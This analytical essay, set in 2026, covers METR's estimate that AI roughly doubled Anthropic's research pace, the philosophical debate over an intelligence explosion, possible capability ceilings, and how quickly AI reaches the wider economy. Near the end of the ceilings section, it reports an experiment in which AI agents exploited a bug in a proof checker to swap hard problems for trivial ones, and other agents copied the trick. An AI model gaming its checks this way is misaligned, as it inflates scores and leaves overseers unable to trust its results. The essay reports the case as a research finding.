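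When AI speeds up individual work, overall AI progress speeds up by less. *My picture of the present in AI*, an essay from earlier in 2026, estimated that AI let engineers work 1.6 times as fast but made overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, because engineering is only one part of research and better algorithms are only one source of progress. If everyone at a laboratory worked 12 times as fast, Greenblatt's formula would make research about 3.9 times as fast on the same compute. Under that formula, research speed would double if staff worked only 3.5 times as fast, so METR's estimate for the company is consistent with staff who are much faster than before but greatly overestimate the gain.

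### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), it involved the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, and METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's summary of the data it received, which covered test scores for internal models, training compute, algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers and spending on AI agents. METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself.

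METR's main measure was Anthropic's internal capabilities index (AECI). Since October 2025, scores on the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR combined this result with everything else it had seen and judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though it wouldn't have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. Most of the team agreed with this judgement.

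The most obvious alternative explanation was that Anthropic had started to increase its training compute faster, but METR was confident that this wasn't the cause. Training compute was still growing and raising scores, but growth at a steady rate adds about the same number of points each year, so it can't explain why the yearly gain rose. If Anthropic had been tripling its training compute every year, and this had supplied half of its earlier progress, compute would have had to grow 27-fold a year to double the pace without any other change. METR had Anthropic's own figures for training compute, and a jump that large would have been hard to miss.

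The acceleration may have causes other than AI. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that people used to skip ideas that would take a day or two to implement, but because of AI they now tried far more of them. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026. If the pace had doubled, AI alone would have made it about 1.8 times as fast. But METR stressed how uncertain the 80 percent figure was, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share.

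The share also seems to have changed over time. METR thought other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Anthropic had likewise attributed the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview to human research, after interviewing the people who made the advances. So part of the early rise came from discoveries made with little help from AI, and the case for a feedback loop depends mainly on evidence from the months that followed.

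Most of the models from those months were not public. METR's data included three unreleased ones, which it called Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them between July and October 2026. METR dated unreleased models by the day most employees could use them, to place them on the same timeline as public releases.

The added models matter because a single jump can look like a faster trend. Suppose a company's scores rise by 10 points a year, jump by 8 points on one day because of a lucky discovery, and then go back to rising by 10 points a year. A line drawn through the year of the jump shows progress at nearly twice the old rate, although the underlying pace hasn't changed. Mowshowitz thinks the public models alone could fit this pattern, with one jump at Mythos and no other change. In that case, later models should have returned to the old rate of improvement, but they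 kept improving faster, which makes a lasting change more plausible. Their scores also raised the estimate from 1.7, which Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model, to 1.9.

### How firm the estimate is

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 understates the uncertainty because it covers error in each model's score but not the choice of models or how METR constructed the index. When METR tried other assumptions about how the difficulty of test tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. An estimate of 1.1 would leave almost no speed-up to explain.

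Including models from all developers reduced the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, so the lower estimate could be the misleading one.

The ratio may also be too high because Anthropic was unusually slow before October 2025. If the company's normal pace was a quarter faster than its pace in those months, the ratio falls from 1.9 to about 1.5. A slow start would also help explain why Mythos Preview looked like a leap on Anthropic's chart but ordinary on Naam's.

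All these figures concern well-specified tasks whose results can be graded by a computer or clear rules. Companies can train models directly on such tasks, so scores may rise faster than the ability to do messier work. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR itself raised this possibility but also noted that the estimate might be too low, because AI could take over more research tasks and speed up progress further.

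Readers can't check most of the evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and METR had the right to tell readers when it did. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement much more than is ideal.

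Mowshowitz infers that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the published index scores. This may be right, since METR says its conclusions rest partly on that evidence. But METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine them. METR had no financial stake in the answer and had not expected to find much acceleration, so an outsider has reason to trust that the acceleration is real, but less reason to trust any exact figure.

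### Whether Anthropic crossed its own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has a threshold for a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. The public version of the company's August 2026 risk report described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. Brinsa reports that the private version, which METR read, was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, and Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low but still considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

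METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models it had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR found it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. After reading her colleagues' assessment, Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and thought that Anthropic had apparently passed the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

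On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. The policy allows this because the threshold covers expected as well as observed acceleration. But the statement adds little to METR's evidence about the present. It is a forecast by a company that was about to sell shares, and investors may well pay more if they believe its technology is about to improve itself.

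### Why twice as fast is not self-sustaining

Naam and METR reached different answers about recent progress mainly because they had different data. Naam used public scores and wrote in September, before METR had published anything about the three unreleased models, so he could not have included them. By contrast, both charts in the dispute over Mythos Preview used the same scores and differed only in what they compared them with.

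Whether the acceleration can sustain itself depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find, how well AI labour can replace experiments, and how much each gain in ability adds to research. The answers depend on which model of research one accepts, so more scores wouldn't settle the question. METR measured progress at a company that was still hiring people and adding compute, whereas self-sustaining acceleration would have to continue without more of either. Naam could therefore be right that the loop is too weak to sustain itself, even if METR is right that research has sped up.

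METR's figures suggest that the loop is still well short of the threshold, which Cunningham and colleagues calculated as a roughly 12-fold gain in research effort between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. If AI has made Anthropic's progress about 1.8 times as fast, it has probably multiplied research effort two- or threefold. Only the Slack polls come close to 12-fold, which is one reason their reliability matters. This comparison is rough, and because it averages over a long period, it could hide a much stronger effect in recent months.

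Suppose AI doubles the pace of progress at a laboratory and then gets no better at research, while staff and compute stay fixed. If algorithmic efficiency had been tripling every year and β is 0.6, progress returns to its old pace after about nine months, by which time efficiency has risen 3.2-fold. For progress to keep accelerating, AI would have to add to research effort faster than new ideas got harder to find.

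AI was still improving at Anthropic, but staff told METR that it sped up research mainly by helping people, with some signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part. According to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI couldn't yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own. METR also saw no evidence that a shortage of compute, data or new algorithmic ideas would stop progress in the next 12 months, and it considered even faster acceleration a significant risk. But its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the eleven weeks as it received more detailed information, and it wasn't confident in its final view.

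## How far beyond human ability the process could go

How fast AI improves and how capable it eventually becomes are separate questions. AI research could speed up every year and then reach a limit just above human ability, or proceed slowly for a century and end far beyond it. The main philosophical arguments about the singularity mix the two questions, so it isn't always clear what a given objection rules out. Nobody has found a good reason to expect a limit near human level, but there is little direct evidence that present methods can go far above that level on every kind of task.

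### Chalmers and Bostrom

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, restated Good's argument using three levels of machine. AI has human-level intelligence, and AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++ is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

1. There will be AI before long, unless something prevents it.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, unless something prevents it.
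3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after, unless something prevents it.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long, unless something prevents it.

The step from AI+ to AI++ relies on the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose a machine is 10 percent more intelligent than its designers and so can design a successor 10 percent more intelligent than itself. If this continues, the 73rd generation is about a thousand times as intelligent as the original designers. That takes 73 years if each generation takes a year, and about six years if each takes a month. The thesis therefore supports a claim about how intelligent the machines could become, while how quickly they get there depends on the generation time.

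The philosopher Nick Bostrom said more about speed in *Superintelligence* (2014). Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, gives his formula as

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of design effort, adjusted for quality. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to raise intelligence by one unit. If the AI supplies effort in proportion to its intelligence, and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. Bostrom also described a case with faster growth, in which he assumed that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, so that a system twice as intelligent needs half as much effort to improve by one unit.

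In his example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. These figures assume that human designers and the AI initially contribute equal effort. With human effort alone, intelligence would only double in those 18 months.

### Thorstad's five reasons for doubt

Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, defines the singularity hypothesis as the claim that the general intelligence of self-improving artificial agents will grow at an accelerating rate for a sustained period. This growth would continue until it caused a fundamental discontinuity in human history, leaving humanity's fate dependent on machines orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

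He grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence. What he doubts is the growth after that. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years, and at 2 percent a year it would take almost 350. He gives five reasons for doubt:

1. **The burden of proof.** Sustained growth of this kind is an extraordinary claim, so it needs extraordinary evidence.
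2. **Harder ideas.** Research is like fishing in a pond where the easiest fish go first. A billion dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s.
3. **Bottlenecks.** A single process that nobody can speed up is enough to slow the whole loop.
4. **Physical constraints.** The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, they are hard to keep cool, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars.
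5. **Weak returns to computing power.** Exponential growth in computing has brought roughly linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs.

Harder ideas and bottlenecks mostly limit how fast the process goes, rather than how far. Research that keeps getting harder can still continue, and a bottleneck matters only until someone removes it. Thorstad's main reason to expect an upper limit is physical constraints, which can also slow progress. Weak returns to computing power affect both speed and the level of ability reached, because they determine how much ability a given technical gain adds. For example, if each doubling of efficiency added 4.5 points on Epoch AI's index, a thousandfold gain would add about 45. That is nearly three times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, but it isn't obviously a thousandfold gain in intelligence.

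One reader of *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, a forum post about Thorstad's paper, replied that economic growth has been speeding up over most of history, so a forecast that this will continue is hardly extraordinary. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the matching curve for population had already stopped fitting the data by the 1970s. The same reader argued more convincingly that even as new ideas become harder to find, AI's research output can grow faster than the difficulty of research, which is Eth and Davidson's condition for an explosion. Thorstad acknowledges that defenders of the singularity hypothesis already account for this growing difficulty in their models, so the disagreement is about the size of its effect.

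Participants also disagreed about the word "sustained". One defended it by comparing AI with world population since 1800, which grew impressively without causing the kind of break in history that the hypothesis describes. A critic answered that the break would come as soon as people were no longer the most intelligent agents in the world, even if growth stopped soon afterwards. The critic is right that a short burst of growth could be enough. How far it would have to go depends on what the machines could do with the extra intelligence, which we can't determine from a definition.

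In *Rebooting the singularity* (2025), Kirk-Giannini and Davidson distinguish a weak version of the singularity hypothesis from a strong one, and argue that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly concludes that the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable, but that self-improvement could plausibly change AI's abilities within a short time in ways that matter for safety. Both positions are compatible with Thorstad's doubts about machines a thousand times as intelligent as people, but they make those doubts less reassuring.

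### His replies to Chalmers and Bostrom

Chalmers supported the proportionality thesis by comparing the computing pioneer Alan Turing with an average person. He suggested that a relatively small advantage in design ability let Turing design a computer, while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. He also argues that Chalmers confuses intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and still unable to design a computer. Both objections seem right. The Turing example shows that returns were once high, but the argument works only if they stay high through dozens of generations.

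Thorstad responds to each of Bostrom's reasons for expecting low recalcitrance. He accepts that the first simulated human brain might be easy to improve, that AI could learn from larger libraries, and that hardware will get better, but he sees no reason why such gains should continue long enough to produce superintelligence. Bostrom also suggested that a single clever software insight might be enough, or that AI might improve rapidly once its general reasoning was good enough. Thorstad thinks these suggestions merely restate the hope for an intelligence explosion.

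Bostrom's historical evidence was Moore's law and advances in software. If capacity doubles every 18 months with constant effort, recalcitrance must be falling. Thorstad objects that effort wasn't constant, since each doubling of chip density took 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. He concludes that recalcitrance was rising.

This conclusion depends on what counts as one unit of improvement. Bostrom defines recalcitrance as the effort needed to add one more unit, not to double the total. After 20 doublings, the next one adds about a million times as many transistors to the same area as the first did. If that takes 18 times as much effort, the effort per added transistor has fallen by a factor of about 58,000. Recalcitrance rises only if each doubling counts as one unit. Thorstad's objection then depends on his other point, that a million times as many transistors didn't make computers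 a million times as intelligent. Without an agreed scale for intelligence, Moore's law can't be used to settle their disagreement.

*Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) also used Bostrom's framework to argue against an explosion. It concluded that the barriers to self-improvement through better algorithms were prohibitively high, and that the cost of data and hardware would limit the other routes. The conclusion about algorithms now looks much more doubtful, because Cunningham and colleagues have since estimated a 700-fold fall in the training time needed to match GPT-2. But many such gains may have depended on growing computing power, so hardware could still limit self-improvement.

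### Walsh's arguments after ten years

*The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016) gave six arguments against runaway growth, though Walsh still expected AI to surpass people in 30 or 40 years. Yampolskiy (2017) replied in *The Singularity May Be Near* that he had made similar arguments a year earlier, but leaned towards expecting a singularity after also weighing the evidence in favour.

The argument that has held up least well is that doing a task well is different from improving one's own ability to do it. Walsh observed that deep learning, the method of training large neural networks, had become good at recognising speech without improving deep learning. People had made all the improvements. By 2026 AI was making some of them, and METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration at Anthropic. A weaker form of the argument still held, because AI couldn't yet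 make the most important contributions on its own.

Walsh also doubted that human intelligence is a special point after which growth takes off, though he allowed that there might be a tipping point of some kind. This is still a good objection to anyone who assumes that an explosion begins when AI matches an average person. It doesn't affect Cunningham and colleagues, because their threshold depends on the strength of the feedback, not on how AI compares with humans.

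He argued that, with diminishing returns, a system might improve itself forever without more than doubling its intelligence. The evidence on returns to research is too weak to rule this out.

Walsh also argued that intelligence might have limits that come from its own complexity, much as people seem unable to maintain more than about 100 to 250 stable relationships. He saw no reason to think that humans are close to such a limit, and little reason to think that it must be far above them. His other argument was that computers cannot solve some problems in a reasonable time, and cannot solve others at all.

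### What the Exponential Time Hypothesis had to do with it

Events in October 2026 bear on the last of these arguments. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report from June 2026 that has since been updated, lists OpenAI's and Anthropic's work on the Exponential Time Hypothesis among AI's recent achievements. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which the solver sets each of n variables to "true" or "false" to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three variables. There are 2^n combinations, so each added variable doubles the time needed to try them all.

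Cleverer methods reduce that factor of two, but the hypothesis was that in the hardest cases each extra variable would always multiply the time by some fixed factor above 1. *The Exponential Time Refutation*, by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow (October 2026), describes OpenAI's machine-checked proof that the hypothesis is false. Anthropic posted its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, and reported that an internal Claude model had found the core method without human input.

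The difference can be very large. Suppose, for illustration, that the new method took 2^√n steps. A puzzle with 100 variables would then take about a thousand steps instead of about 10^30. But a puzzle with 10,000 variables would still take about 10^30 steps, which would keep a machine that does a billion billion steps a second busy for about 40,000 years.

The refutation leaves open whether P equals NP. The two are equal exactly when some method always solves 3-SAT within a fixed power of n, such as n³ steps. A method that takes 2^√n steps would refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis without settling P versus NP, because 2^√n eventually exceeds every fixed power of n. The refutation also does not help with undecidable problems, such as predicting for every possible program whether it will ever stop.

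Walsh's argument therefore survives, since it depended only on some problems remaining out of reach. But there is now less reason to trust a limit that rests on an unproved conjecture. Many results about the difficulty of other problems assumed the hypothesis, so they no longer show that those problems are hard, although the problems may still be.

Computational complexity is not a strong reason to expect a ceiling near human level, because people face the same limits. Chess programs already play far better than any person, even though no machine will ever work out perfect chess by searching every possible game. A practical ceiling would require problems for which even good approximate answers are out of reach. Walsh thought such problems exist. Genewein and colleagues agree that theorems showing this would be informative, but they say that theory is much less useful for approximate solutions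 than for exact ones.

### Faster thinking and greater intelligence

Walsh's remaining argument is that speed isn't intelligence, because a dog that thought faster still wouldn't play chess. Hutter (2012) had already examined the difference in detail in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, distinguishing a speed explosion (a rapid increase in computing resources) from an intelligence explosion, in which intelligence rises far beyond the human level.

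Imagine a society of software minds living in a simulated world. If the computer runs the whole simulation twice as fast, the inhabitants notice only that the world outside seems to have slowed down. They live through a year in six months of our time, but none of them becomes more intelligent. If the computer speeds up only the minds and not their surroundings, they can think longer about each thing they observe. Their decisions should improve, but perhaps only up to a point, because more thinking can't replace information they don't have.

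Adding more minds instead of faster ones also has uncertain effects. Hutter noted that an ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant, but he saw no clear tendency for decisions to improve as more individuals take part. He also considered an intelligence explosion implausible on a fixed amount of computing power, even with better algorithms. If he is right, a software intelligence explosion would soon reach a limit. But he gave little argument for this view, and wrote before the large gains in algorithmic efficiency of the past decade.

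The distinction matters less to people outside the simulation. A workforce of AIs no cleverer than today's researchers, but ten times as fast and a thousand times as numerous, might still produce discoveries faster than anyone could follow. Ord's "labour explosion" could be of this kind. Whether it led to greater intelligence would depend on what the workers discovered.

### Where the ceilings might be

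Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence: more computing power and data, new kinds of AI design, large groups of cooperating AIs, and recursive self-improvement. They define superintelligence as AI that can outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and do so perhaps ten times faster. They think AI, at least in groups, is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, but they leave open whether any particular obstacle would stop progress or only slow it.

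Intelligence may have a maximum. In noughts and crosses, perfect play is so simple that a superintelligence could only draw against a careful child. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but it is so far out of reach that players can still improve a lot. For intelligence in general, Hutter uses a measure he developed with Shane Legg. It averages an agent's performance over every task that a computer could in principle pose, with more weight on simple tasks, and gives a score between 0 and 1. A theoretical agent called AIXI has the highest score, but no real computer can run it.

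Hutter points out that whether a maximum score rules out an intelligence explosion depends on where people are on the scale. If they are near the bottom, machines could rise so far above them that the maximum wouldn't matter. If they are near the top, even an AI with enormous computing power would be cleverer than people, but people could still understand it. Hutter doubts that people are near the top but can't exclude it.

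Resources could impose a much earlier limit. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which combines the amount of hardware with the efficiency of algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. Spending on hardware contributes a factor of 2.5, better chips 1.5, and better algorithms 3. If this continued for ten years, effective compute would rise ten-billion-fold. Spending can't grow at that rate forever, because AI would eventually need more money and energy than the economy could provide. But even if spending stopped growing, the other two factors would reduce the cost of running a given AI at least fourfold a year, or about a millionfold in ten years.

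Those figures assume that chips keep improving. Thorstad's evidence suggests that engineers can't shrink transistors much further, and moving data between thousands of chips is becoming another limit. The laws of physics also set a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information and a maximum speed for signals, but Hutter judged that computers were still extremely far from these bounds. Engineering and cost are therefore likely to limit chips first, and that limit could last for years without being permanent.

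Today's neural networks may also have a ceiling. Their parameters are normally fixed after training, so they don't keep learning from experience as people do. Genewein and colleagues report a fairly broad consensus that the current basic approach is not enough even for human-level general intelligence, although researchers are adding to it quickly. Giving a current model more time to think improves its performance only up to a point. Progress in individual models could stop if no one finds a better design, but a new design wouldn't have the same limit.

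Alexander Lerchner, one of the report's authors, suggests that AI trained on human writing may be confined to human concepts. Genewein and colleagues consider it highly improbable that a modern model could work its way to general relativity if it learned from as much text as today's models do, but only from science before Newton. Even if the model proposed new concepts, someone would have to test them in physical experiments, which take time.

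A lack of superhuman examples isn't always a barrier. DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman play in chess, shogi and Go by learning from its own games, and the mathematical results of autumn 2026 went beyond anything in the training data. But games and mathematics have clear rules for success, and Ord argued that solving a mathematical problem is different from creating the concepts that make it worth posing.

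A limit on each individual AI might not limit a group. Human companies need layers of management partly because no one can talk to every employee, but many copies of an AI manager could. Kirk-Giannini argued in a forum discussion of *Rebooting the singularity* that copying one excellent researcher could be better than hiring, because a growing company has to recruit weaker and weaker candidates. A critic replied that in a company of copies, all of them would have the same blind spots. Genewein and colleagues treat the benefit of large, uniform groups as an open question.

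Finally, developers need a way to tell whether a system has improved, and this gets harder once it is better than the people judging it. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI agents tried to prove difficult mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others copied the method. Some agents reported this and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no way to stop the cheating. In a self-improvement loop, an error like this could raise systems' scores for many generations without improving their ability.

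### How high the ceiling would have to be

An intelligence explosion is compatible with a ceiling on ability far above human level, but not with a low one. Suppose ability A follows the standard equation with an exponent of 2, and progress fades as A approaches a ceiling K, so that dA/dt = A²(1 − A/K), where human level is A = 1 and time is measured in years.

| Ceiling, as a multiple of human level | Doubling time at the start, by the current growth rate | Shortest doubling time | Ability after one year |
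|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17 months | 17 months | 1.6 |
| 10 | 9 months | 3 months | 4.8 |
| 1,000 | 8 months | 1 day | About 185 |

In this model, the growth rate rises only until ability is halfway to the ceiling. With a ceiling at twice the human level, growth slows from the start. With a ceiling at 1,000 times the human level, it looks much like growth towards infinity for about a year, although a minimum generation time would rule out doublings as short as a day. Early acceleration is poor evidence of how high the ceiling is, because the first few months would look almost the same with a ceiling of 10 times the human level as with one of 1,000.

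AI now plays chess and Go better than the best people, which shows that human skill can be far below what is possible, even in games that people have studied for centuries. But these are narrow fields, and the room for improvement varies greatly between tasks. In noughts and crosses there is none, because people can already play perfectly. Hutter argued more broadly that, since people are more intelligent than dogs and dogs more intelligent than worms, it would be a strange coincidence if the scale ended with us. This is a reason to expect some room above human level, but it doesn't show how much.

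The ceiling that matters most for a near-term explosion is the one on systems that companies could build in the next few years. Researchers could look for it by checking whether new models still gain as much from extra computing power as older ones did, and whether groups of AIs keep improving as more AIs are added. They could also train a model only on old scientific texts and see whether it arrives at any concept that scientists discovered later. Existing benchmarks are less useful because many top out near the level of human experts, so researchers can't tell from a perfect score whether the ceiling is just above that level or a thousand times higher.

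## From faster AI research to change in the wider world

AI could improve very quickly inside a few companies while most of the economy changed slowly. A laboratory can test many new ideas in days or weeks, but a hospital that wants to use the resulting model has to check that it is safe, fit it into its staff's work and satisfy regulators. How long the delay lasts depends on whether AI that is good at AI research is also good at other work, and on how quickly the rest of society can adopt it. In 2026 AI's abilities grew much faster than economic output, which fits both the main forecast of fast change and the main forecast of slow change.

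### Narrow and broad abilities

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help to improve AI's algorithms, from broad ones, which produce economically valuable work. The self-improvement loop needs only narrow abilities. If AI becomes extremely good at reducing the compute needed for training but no better at negotiating contracts or running building sites, algorithmic efficiency can accelerate without economic growth speeding up.

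Broad ability will accelerate along with efficiency only if it keeps responding to efficiency gains. Suppose the elasticities of the two feedback loops add up to 1.1, so that efficiency accelerates, but every 1 percent gain in efficiency also reduces the elasticity of broad ability to efficiency by 0.2 percent. The total for broad ability is then 1.1 − 0.2, or 0.9, which is below 1, so its growth rate falls by about 7 percent each time efficiency doubles. People outside the laboratory would see AI's usefulness grow more and more slowly even while research inside the laboratory sped up.

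A shortage of data could make progress uneven across fields. Computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems, but much practical work can't be scored automatically and lacks good records to learn from. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think that narrow abilities are more likely than broad ones to accelerate in the near term. They imagine AI solving old mathematical puzzles and finding new materials through computational chemistry, while progress in messier fields remains slow.

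They also admit that their division between narrow and broad progress is too sharp. A system built only to raise benchmark scores might discover how to learn from very few examples, or how to keep learning while in use, and narrow progress would then quickly become broad. The available measurements are inconclusive. Scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index have risen by a roughly constant amount with each doubling of training compute, so their best guess is that the gain in ability from each doubling isn't shrinking. But the index combines benchmarks, and it may mostly measure narrow ability.

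### A century of progress in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years. They don't rely on a software intelligence explosion, which they consider about as likely as not. Their argument concerns how fast AI labour would keep growing after it had matched human research labour:

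1. Human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year.
2. AI research effort grows about 25-fold a year, because the cost of running a model of a given ability falls tenfold and the compute available to run models grows 2.5-fold.
3. At some point AI will contribute as much research effort as all the world's human researchers. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this is likely within two decades and possible within years.
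4. Even if training runs stop growing at that point and no software explosion follows, AI research effort will still grow fivefold a year, through better algorithms (2.5-fold) and more chips to run models on (twofold). After ten years it will be about ten million times as large.
5. A century of progress in a decade requires research effort to grow about 600-fold over the decade, after allowing for duplicated work and for ideas getting harder to find.
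6. Physical experiments will slow things down, so the requirement might really be 10,000-fold. Ten-million-fold growth is still a thousand times more than that.

The margin is so wide that errors in the growth rates hardly matter. If AI research effort grew only threefold a year after matching human effort, it would still rise about 59,000-fold in ten years. Steps 3 and 6 of the argument are more open to challenge.

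Step 3 requires AI that can do almost all the thinking involved in research, in every important field. If AI improves faster only at narrow tasks, it may not reach that point for a long time, however cheap it becomes to run.

The allowance in step 6 is an assumption, and it may have the wrong form. If thinking is a poor substitute for laboratory work, no amount of extra thinking can make up for a shortage of equipment. Fitting a century of progress into a decade requires an average speedup of tenfold, but the manufacturing figures imply a sixfold ceiling for AI research. If other sciences had the same ceiling, they would fall short unless they also got much more equipment.

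MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that the necessary laboratories would be built, because the rewards for building them would be enormous. They add that AI could put the equivalent of millions of years of human work into planning the most useful experiments and analysing the results. They also argue that the slowest fields don't determine the average rate of progress, so mathematics, computer science and simulation could supply a century's worth of progress even if medicine made none.

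This last reply makes the forecast easier to fulfil but less dramatic. The century after 1925 changed people's lives through inventions such as antibiotics, contraceptives, jet aircraft and nuclear weapons, all of which people had to build and test. A century of progress in mathematics would be extraordinary, but most people could go for years without noticing it.

Larger changes would need what MacAskill and Moorhouse call an industrial explosion, in which robots that can do skilled manual work build factories that make more robots, without waiting for human workers. Judging by how fast manufacturers can already produce factories and robots, they think output could double every few years or even every few months. In 2025 they compared the dexterity of general-purpose robots with that of an extremely drunk person, and they expect a gradual start because people would have to help build the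 first capable robots.

Part of their concern is that human decisions wouldn't speed up along with the technology. At ten times the historical pace, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days.

### Why adoption could take decades

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a very different conclusion in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to major technologies such as electricity or the internet. Researchers first invent new methods, and companies turn these into products. People and firms then have to adopt the products, and society may have to change its organisations, laws and habits to benefit from them. Because there is a separate limit on how fast each stage can happen, Narayanan and Kapoor expect the largest effects to take decades even if AI methods improve arbitrarily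 fast.

Safety is one reason organisations are slow to adopt newer AI methods. An earlier study compiled about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether someone will commit a crime, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. More complex models can fail in ways that testing doesn't reveal. A tool from the health software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Its predictions relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

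AI may also need experience that it can't get quickly. AlphaZero learned to play chess in hours because losing a practice game does no harm. Self-driving cars also improve through practice, but they have taken more than two decades to develop because road testing could expand only as fast as safety allowed. *Lab vs. Life* contrasts this view with the scenario *AI 2027*, in which a company develops superintelligence in relative isolation. If broad abilities depend on real-world practice, slow adoption also limits how good AI becomes.

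Adoption figures can also mislead. About 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. The study that Narayanan and Kapoor cite estimated the resulting gain in labour productivity at less than one percent.

Narayanan made the argument more conditional in a July 2026 lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, saying that the framework holds unless there is some future discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. But he argued that no achievement in a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work. Even if an AI designed its own successor, clinical trials would still often take 10 to 15 years, and companies would still have to reorganise before they could use the AI well. He thought this reorganisation would take decades and had hardly begun, even in software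 engineering.

He also noted that in his group's tests of models released over about two years, accuracy rose dramatically but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. An agent with 70 percent accuracy is useful if it always succeeds at the same tasks, because a company can give it only those. If it fails at random, someone has to check everything it does.

Narayanan's claim that AI was nowhere near the creative leaps of great scientists has held up less well, since OpenAI released its mathematical results three months later. But he expected AI to do best in subjects with checkable answers, such as mathematics.

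### What the figures for 2026 show

The Remote Labor Index is the clearest evidence that progress hasn't been purely narrow. It gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often evaluators judge their work at least as good as a human professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025), which introduced the benchmark, reported that the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent, about twice the score of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

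This is a very large gain in 13 months on work that clients had paid for. Most projects still fall below a professional standard, so an employer would have to check the results. Suppose that checking a project takes a tenth as long as doing it, and that a person redoes every failed project from scratch. At a success rate of 2.5 percent, using AI would take 7.5 percent longer than working without it. At 41.3 percent, people would get about 1.5 times as much done, and at 90 percent, five times as much. Employers may therefore have had good reason to ignore AI for such projects in 2025, and may have much less reason now.

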